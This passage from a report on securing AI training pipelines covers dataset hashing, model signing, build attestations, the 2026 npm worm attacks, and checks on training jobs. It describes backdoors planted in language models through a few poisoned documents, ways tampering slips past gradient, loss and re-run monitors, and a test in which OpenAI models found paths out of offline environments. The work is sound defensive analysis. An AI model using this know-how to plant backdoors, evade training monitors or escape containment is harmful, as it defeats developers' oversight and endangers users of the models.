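Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash if the hash function is modern. Suppose the company with the coding assistant receives its vendor's 50,000 examples on March 3. It hashes the dataset and stores the hash where only the security team can write. Before every run, the training job recomputes the hash and stops if it has changed.

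If an intruder edits 32 examples on March 20, the next run stops. But if one of the vendor's annotators planted the 32 examples in February, the hash from March 3 already covers them and every later check will pass. The checks confirm only that all the company's runs use the same poisoned data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before the data was published.

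Hashes suit sources that should stay the same, such as the image collections that attackers could alter by buying expired domains. They help less with a fresh web crawl, because web pages often change for ordinary reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with. A developer can hash the crawl after collecting it, but the hash can only be used to detect later changes.

### Signing a model

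A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the approval. A model usually consists of several files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signer therefore lists every file and its hash in a manifest. The signature covers the whole list. If an attacker hid code in one of the smaller files beside the weights, as in one version of Sleepy Pickle, verification would fail.

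Sigstore is a signing service that can tie a signature to an online account or an automated workflow, so the signer doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. It also keeps a public log of signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Users of the tool name the signer they expect, because an attacker can use their own account to produce a valid signature.

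### Build attestations and SLSA

A build attestation is a signed statement about how an automated process made a file. It typically names the repository, the source version, the workflow and the service that ran it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far users can rely on such statements.

At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance record. An impostor who publishes a package under a similar name can't produce a record that points to the real repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that no build can plant files in a cache that another will use or reach the credentials that sign the record. npm's built-in attestations meet Level 2, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

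Attestations would have helped with only one of the two LiteLLM attacks. If LiteLLM had published attestations in March and its users had required them, their installers would have rejected the files that attackers uploaded directly. The October release came from the company's own pipeline, so it would have passed the check.

### Miasma at Red Hat

The 32 malicious npm packages of June 2026 belonged to Red Hat. Attackers released more than 90 versions of them, according to Microsoft (2026). Installing one ran a program that stole credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, then used them to infect other packages. NSFOCUS attributes the malware, called Miasma, to TeamPCP, but the code of an earlier worm from that group had been public since May, so somebody else could have adapted it.

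Red Hat released these packages through trusted publishing, a system meant to replace stored passwords. GitHub gives a running workflow a short-lived token that identifies it, and npm accepts a package if the token matches details that the maintainers registered in advance. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) lists these details as the organization, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, a GitHub "environment". An environment can restrict which branches are allowed to publish. Without one, a workflow on any branch can publish the package.

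The attackers controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. Changes to the main branch needed review, so they created temporary branches, each containing a new workflow file with the registered filename. GitHub ran each file as soon as it arrived, and npm accepted the packages because it checked the file's name but not its contents. Boost Security recovered nine branches from one part of the attack, each of which had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

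Boost Security inferred Red Hat's settings because publishing from arbitrary branches had worked. It suspected that the attackers took over the account through malware on a developer's computer, but had not confirmed this either. CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026) asserts that the credentials had been in logs of stolen data for nearly seven weeks.

In *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), Red Hat also blames a compromised GitHub account. It removed the malicious versions from npm. It did not release its web console, which uses the packages, during the attack, and its publishing process strips out scripts that run on installation. On June 3 it was still checking whether any product build contained the malicious code, but told customers they did not need to do anything.

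### What the attestations recorded

The malicious packages carried valid attestations because the attackers got Red Hat's genuine publishing process to sign them. Microsoft's account calls the attestations "authentic" in one place and "forged" in another. The word "forged" could suggest that somebody broke the signatures, which the attackers did not need to do.

Boost Security examined the provenance record for one malicious package and found that it correctly listed Red Hat's repository, the workflow file, the commit and a branch called "oidc-61fff775", which had existed for about a second. Anyone who read the branch name would have had good reason to reject the package. But users typically check only that a package has a valid attestation from the expected repository. They took a pass to mean that Red Hat had approved the release, but it showed only that a workflow in Red Hat's repository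 had built it. Boost Security compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted but not that the website is honest.

Checking the branch would not have been enough in two similar attacks. On May 11, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. Their worm then infected packages belonging to other organizations, including the AI company Mistral. The attackers began by proposing a change to TanStack's code, and an unsafe workflow ran it with the repository's privileges, a weakness that Trivy also had. The change left malicious files in a cache. When the real release workflow used the cache, the malicious code read the publishing token from the machine's memory.

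Pixee's *The Attestation Forged Itself* (2026) and several other reports described TanStack's attestations as Level 3. SLSA's maintainers correct this to Level 2 and argue that a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. They have an interest in defending the standard, but their argument is sound, since Level 3 forbids builds from sharing a cache in this way. They also acknowledge that the unsafe workflow was outside the standard's scope.

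In July, an attacker used an automated account belonging to the open-source project AsyncAPI to push malicious commits to branches that publish automatically. The project's normal workflows then released five malicious package versions. Microsoft found that the packages' attestations correctly identified the repositories, commits and workflows, though nobody had authorized the commits. A developer had demonstrated a weakness in one of the project's workflows in April, and a proposed fix was still under review at the time of the attack.

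| Attack | Branch in the attestation | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | The main branch | An alert, because both workflow runs that published packages ended in failure |
| Red Hat, June | A temporary branch | Checking the branch name |
| AsyncAPI, July | Real release branches | Requiring evidence that somebody had reviewed the commit |

SLSA has added a Source Track for the evidence in the last row. It records whether the repository required review and who took part. If review is required, an attacker with only one developer's account would need a second person's approval, though an administrator may be able to turn the requirement off.

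### Vapi, Microsoft and later attacks

That happened at Vapi, a company that makes voice software for AI agents, two days after the Red Hat attack. According to Vapi, the worm used an access token from a developer's personal GitHub account. The developer had elevated permissions in a few repositories, which the worm used to disable branch protection. It published four malicious versions of Vapi's npm package, and the company removed them within three hours. Vapi found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data. Vapi doesn't discuss attestations in its account of the attack.

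Vapi also reports that nobody downloaded the malicious versions. That is surprising, because Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the package normally gets more than 408,000 downloads a month, or about 1,700 in three hours. Many of those downloads were probably for older, pinned versions. Likhith counted more than 286 malicious versions across 57 compromised packages in this wave.

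The worm then moved to source repositories, where package attestations don't help because nobody installs a package. It added settings files that ran the malware when a developer opened the project in a code editor or an AI coding agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories on June 5. NSFOCUS lists sample AI applications and a repository called "llm-fine-tuning" among the disabled repositories. A data scientist who copied training code from such a repository could have run the malware before starting any training.

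Malicious packages with valid attestations continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another case in September. In October, Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) described a flaw in trusted publishing itself. The 1,500 figure is the number of packages at risk, not the number compromised.

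### What provenance does well

Provenance is a strong defense against substitution. Pixee describes how attackers changed four version tags of a popular GitHub component to point to Miasma code. Pinning the component by hash would have protected a project from this change, and hash pinning would also have protected LiteLLM's build from the malicious scanner in March.

Independent rebuilding can catch some attacks that attestations miss. Another organization builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. The malicious files in TanStack's cache were not in the source, so the rebuilt package would have differed from the published one. Rebuilding would not have exposed the AsyncAPI attack, because the malicious code was in the source.

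Records also help investigators after an attack. The Red Hat attackers deleted their temporary branches, and npm removed the malicious packages, but Sigstore's public log still listed the branch name and commit behind each build. Boost Security matched these with GitHub's activity records to identify the account that had pushed the code. This narrowed the search to one maintainer's credentials and ruled out a flaw in the normal release process.

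A company can use the same approach to find which of its models used a bad source. Suppose it has 12 models and has recorded the hash of every dataset used to train each one. A vendor then announces that a batch of examples was poisoned. The records show that three models trained on the batch and that a fourth started from one of those three. The company can withdraw those four and keep the other eight in service, whereas without the records it would have to suspect all 12.

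### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), nothing on sharing sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model is the one its developer meant to produce. A signature can provide that evidence, but only if the developer signs at the right moment. Users can detect a later swap if the training job signs the checkpoint as soon as it finishes, but a publishing workflow that signs whatever file it receives may sign an attacker's replacement.

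*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented a common format for model signatures. OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle have integrated the format. The clearest evidence of adoption is NVIDIA's report, in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, that it has signed all of its own models in NGC since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) also uses NVIDIA as its example.

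No major site appears to have published what share of its models are signed, and one company's policy doesn't show how common signing is. Nobody seems to have measured how many users verify signatures, either. An unchecked signature gives no protection at the time of download, though it may still help investigators later.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a known flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

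On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain for an AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of information that supplement rather than replace the ordinary list of software components. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the guidance to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July, CISA and its partners separately updated their requirements for ordinary SBOMs in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

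The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. There seems to be no published count of developers who produce these lists. Users have to trust the supplier who writes one, because proving that a model was trained on the listed data takes evidence from the training run.

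### What official guidance asks for

The main official guidance on data provenance is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks organizations to keep a signed, append-only record of their training data, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version. Before a training run, the organization should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database.

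These measures would make it much harder for an intruder or an employee to edit a dataset unnoticed. A company such as Mercor could use a record like this to show its customers whether anyone changed their data during a breach.

The guidance also recommends requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certification, because a supplier can honestly certify a poisoned dataset if it hasn't detected the poisoning.

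The advice on web data is less convincing. The agencies acknowledge that a crawl has no trusted curators and suggest relying on material that appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it could favor the Pravda network, which has about 150. The agencies also advise organizations that can't vet web-crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

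Later experiments contradict the guidance's advice to add clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this won't stop a backdoor with a rare trigger, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can strengthen one.

No agency appears to have formally replaced the guidance. The closest successor is the Australian document on AI supply chains, published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. Its co-signers include the NSA but not CISA. The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further than the earlier guidance by telling organizations to require a bill of materials for AI systems. It also recommends testing outside data on isolated machines before moving it to internal systems, and keeping a registry of model versions that staff have tested and approved.

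## Review of training jobs: inspection, monitoring and re-running

Provenance records can show which files a company had, but not what its training job did with them. To find that out, the company has to review the job. Before launch, a second person can approve the code, the data list and the settings. During the run, staff can watch the loss, the data that the job reads and its network traffic. Afterwards, they can repeat part of the run and compare the results.

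There is much less public evidence on job review than on data filters. Researchers have tested filters on many published poisoning attacks and reported recall and false positive rates. The tests of run monitoring described below used accidental errors, and the test of re-running used simulated cheating on small models. Banerjee writes that there is no security framework for integrity comparable to the one that RAND, a research organization, wrote for keeping model weights secret.

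Before a company pretrains a model, an insider could add a data source that isn't on the approved list, or change the loss function so that the model also learns a backdoor. An outsider could get 250 poisoned documents into a web crawl that the company has approved.

| Tampering | Before launch | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted data source | A reviewer may see it in the code or settings | A log of the data read can reveal it | Repeating the run with the listed data gives different weights |
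| Changed loss function | A reviewer may see it in the code | A separate calculation of the loss can reveal it | Repeating the run with the approved code gives different weights |
| 250 poisoned documents in an approved source | The source is on the list | The job reads only approved data | Repeating the run gives the same weights, apart from normal variation |

### Approval before launch

Approval gives little protection if an insider can get a harmless job approved and then edit it before it runs. To prevent this, the request can list the exact version of the code, a hash for each dataset, and settings such as the learning rate, and the program that launches jobs can reject any job that differs. Build attestations can help show that packaged code was built from the approved version.

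A reviewer can easily spot an unlisted data source if its address appears in the settings, but it is harder to spot if an imported package downloads the data. A reviewer can find a second objective in the loss only by reading the code that calculates the loss, which may be in an outside library that nobody submitted for review.

Even careful reviewers are unreliable at catching sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people and language models missed most of the flaws that a researcher had planted in machine-learning experiments.

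Approval by a second person also fails if one attacker controls both accounts, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM.

### Testing the code before a long run

A company can run short tests on training code as well as read it. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses for this. The system compares each part of a training job with a reference that the tested code did not produce. For example, it passes sample datasets through the training software and checks every row against the output of the model's official tools. It also recalculates the loss and the change in the weights. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, and a person approves the plan and confirms each problem.

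In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, meaning training continued with a falling loss and no error message. In one case, the software swapped the rows and columns of 32 blocks of weights as it loaded a model. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, so the run passed the test for stable training. In another case, the software left out the end-of-reply token, so the model did not learn to end its replies.

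Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by comparison with trusted references and only one by testing whole runs.

Such comparisons could catch a crude change to the loss function, because Plumbline checks the value of the loss, unlike the library tests described earlier. Another Plumbline check compares the gradient from one training step with the gradient from a reference program:

s = ‖g − g(ref)‖ / ‖g(ref)‖

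Here g is the gradient from the training software, g(ref) is the reference gradient, and the double bars denote size. A step fails the check if s is more than four times the normal noise. Wen and colleagues estimate that noise by repeating a run and by changing the precision of the arithmetic. In their tests, s reached 3.44 times the noise in steps with no known defect and was at least 4.35 times the noise in steps that failed because of a known defect. The gap is narrow, and an attacker who knew the cutoff could try to stay below it.

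Malicious code can also detect a short test and behave normally until the test ends. Sleepy Pickle similarly checked the computer's time zone before acting. A company could make this evasion harder by repeating the comparison at unannounced points during the real run.

### Loss curves, data logs and network traffic

Most run monitoring starts with the loss. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes current practice as relying on coarse, noisy signals that developers sample only periodically. Even a serious fault may barely affect these signals. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example in which a program with a silent bug had nearly the same loss curve as a correct program for many steps.

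A few poisoned documents barely change the average training loss. In the nonsense-backdoor experiment, poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If the loss on those tokens were 10 units higher than on ordinary text, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016. Testing checkpoints during training would probably not help either, since poisoned models can match clean ones on benchmarks. An attacker who changes the loss function can also make the program report only the ordinary part of the loss.

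The loss is more useful for detecting crude damage. Banerjee points out that adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump, which developers could see by comparing it with the loss recorded for saved checkpoints. He suspects that some developers are working too fast to check.

A company can catch an unlisted data source by logging what the job reads. A separate program can hash each example and check the hash against the approved list. If the program monitors only the storage system, it will miss poisoned copies that the training code creates in memory. It can catch those copies by recording examples just before they enter the model, but it then has to run close to code that the attacker may control. Neither version would flag the 250 poisoned documents in the approved crawl, because their hashes are on the list.

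Network monitoring can expose a job that downloads extra data or sends secrets out, and a company can also cut the job off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which OpenAI uses to contain models still in development. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, the models found new paths to the internet, so a company can't assume that an offline environment is fully isolated. An insider can also change the loss function, or add data already in the company's storage, without an outside connection.

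Reinforcement learning creates another task for monitors, because a model that uses tools during training can itself do harm. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an October report for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began in July. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published the same month, says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring looks for misbehaving models, so it doesn't replace checks on the training data and code.

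### What TrainCheck catches

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more detailed monitor called TrainCheck. It records what happens in training programs known to work, such as official tutorials, and looks for rules that they follow. For example, an instruction to update the weights should change them, and chips holding copies of the same weights should keep those copies identical. TrainCheck also works out when each rule applies, since some chips are supposed to hold different parts of a model. It then checks new jobs for violations.

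An error in the 2022 training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, partly motivated the researchers. A bug made copies of some weights on different chips drift apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers didn't notice the bug for 10 days. When the researchers reproduced it on a small scale, it took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

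They tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors in all:

| Monitor | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20, each within one training step |
| Three methods that watch signals such as loss and accuracy | 2 of 20 between them |
| Tools that check the dimensions of the data | 1 of 20 |

TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs. Its false positive rate was below 2% when it learned its rules from five or six similar programs. A developer may still have a lot to read. In one investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which only 52 were relevant. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%.

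TrainCheck was designed to find accidental errors, and deliberate tampering doesn't have to break any of its rules. A job with a second objective in its loss still calculates gradients, updates the weights and keeps copies of the weights identical. TrainCheck stores hashes of the gradients and weights instead of their values, so it can't detect that the weights are moving in an unusual direction. It also couldn't detect that some training examples came from an unlisted source.

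One of the two errors TrainCheck missed was in the code that saves checkpoints, where an attacker could substitute different weights. TrainCheck also inserts its checks into the training program, so malicious code in the same program might be able to turn them off.

### Repeating part of the run

A company could check a finished job by repeating all of it, but this would double the cost of training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper method that repeats only some segments of the job. The method is meant for an outside checker, such as a regulator, dealing with a trainer who might lie about the data. A company could also apply it to its own jobs if it suspected tampering by an insider or an intruder.

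The trainer records the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The trainer also has to derive the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This makes it very hard for the trainer to substitute another dataset afterwards, or to arrange the examples so that their order plants a backdoor.

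The checker then looks at each segment between two checkpoints. Models briefly memorize what they have just seen, so the checker takes 1% of a segment's examples and calculates a score for each one:

M = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

The score should jump at the checkpoint right after the segment. If it doesn't, the model may not have trained on those examples. The checker also looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. These tests use about 1.3% of the computation of the original training.

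Finally, the checker retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones, starting each from the checkpoint before it. If the new weights are too far from the recorded ones, the record is probably false.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a small GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, dividing its training into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. The method detected a false record that joined two different runs, as well as checkpoints produced by averaging weights instead of training. It could also detect that a trainer had skipped some of the declared data.

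Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The memorization test missed it because the checker can't test examples it doesn't know about. Retraining a segment revealed the additions, but the smallest was 5% of the segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in the nonsense experiment held about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues give no minimum detectable amount, but they warn that the method can miss a modest addition to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. An insider who adds 250 documents from an unlisted source might therefore pass this test.

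The checker also has to retrain the right segments. Suppose it picks 3 of the 18 at random. If nine segments contain extra data, it has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 17%. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move noticeably further, so the checker knows where to look, but a small addition may not have a noticeable effect.

Re-running a training job with the approved code would expose a changed loss function, because the resulting weights would be different. If the checker re-runs the altered code instead, it will get the same tampered weights and find nothing wrong. The company therefore needs to keep the approved code where the people under suspicion can't edit it.

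The seed has to come from data that exists before training starts, so the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training in which the model generates much of its own training data as it goes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limitation.

### Why repeated runs don't match exactly

Two runs that nobody has tampered with can end with slightly different weights, even with the same data, code and seed, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

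Training involves huge numbers of additions, which chips perform in parallel. The order of these additions can depend on the type and number of chips, the software version and which calculation finishes first. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different result, and these differences can grow as each step builds on the last. Someone who checks a job by re-running it must therefore accept results that are close but not identical. Allowing larger differences reduces false alarms but makes cheating easier to hide.

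Later researchers have tried to set this limit more carefully. TTrace bases its threshold on a calculation of how large rounding errors can become during training. Wen and colleagues measured the variation directly. In one test, the loss in repeated runs differed by at most 0.02%. A run resumed from a checkpoint with a faulty counter differed by up to 3.7%, so the fault was easy to see. Adding 250 poisoned documents to a large pretraining run would change the average loss by far less than 0.02%.

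Some newer systems look for exact matches. Wen and colleagues describe ForgeTrain, in which a coding agent builds training software that must reproduce selected results from a trusted framework bit for bit. They also describe OpGuard, which finds the first operation where two comparable runs differ. If a company could make its own runs exactly repeatable, it would no longer need to allow for rounding, and a single undeclared document would normally change the result of the segment that contained it.

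### Poison in a trusted source

Even a perfect repeat would reproduce a backdoor that came from the approved crawl, because the 250 documents are part of the declared data.

Banerjee suggests that the company could also use a reliable record of the training data to run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. Because the trigger is somewhere in the data, the run would include it without anyone having to guess what it was.

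Running a model on all the pretraining data would be expensive. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so a full pass through the data would take about a third as much as pretraining. Having the model write long responses would take more.

The company would also have to recognize the bad behavior, which is harder when it is a missing permission check than when it is gibberish. Banerjee thinks this may be manageable because only a few kinds of backdoor behavior are truly dangerous. Some backdoors might still stay hidden. The terminal-command backdoor came from technical prose but did its damage when an agent received a request, so a model that only reread the prose might never run the command.
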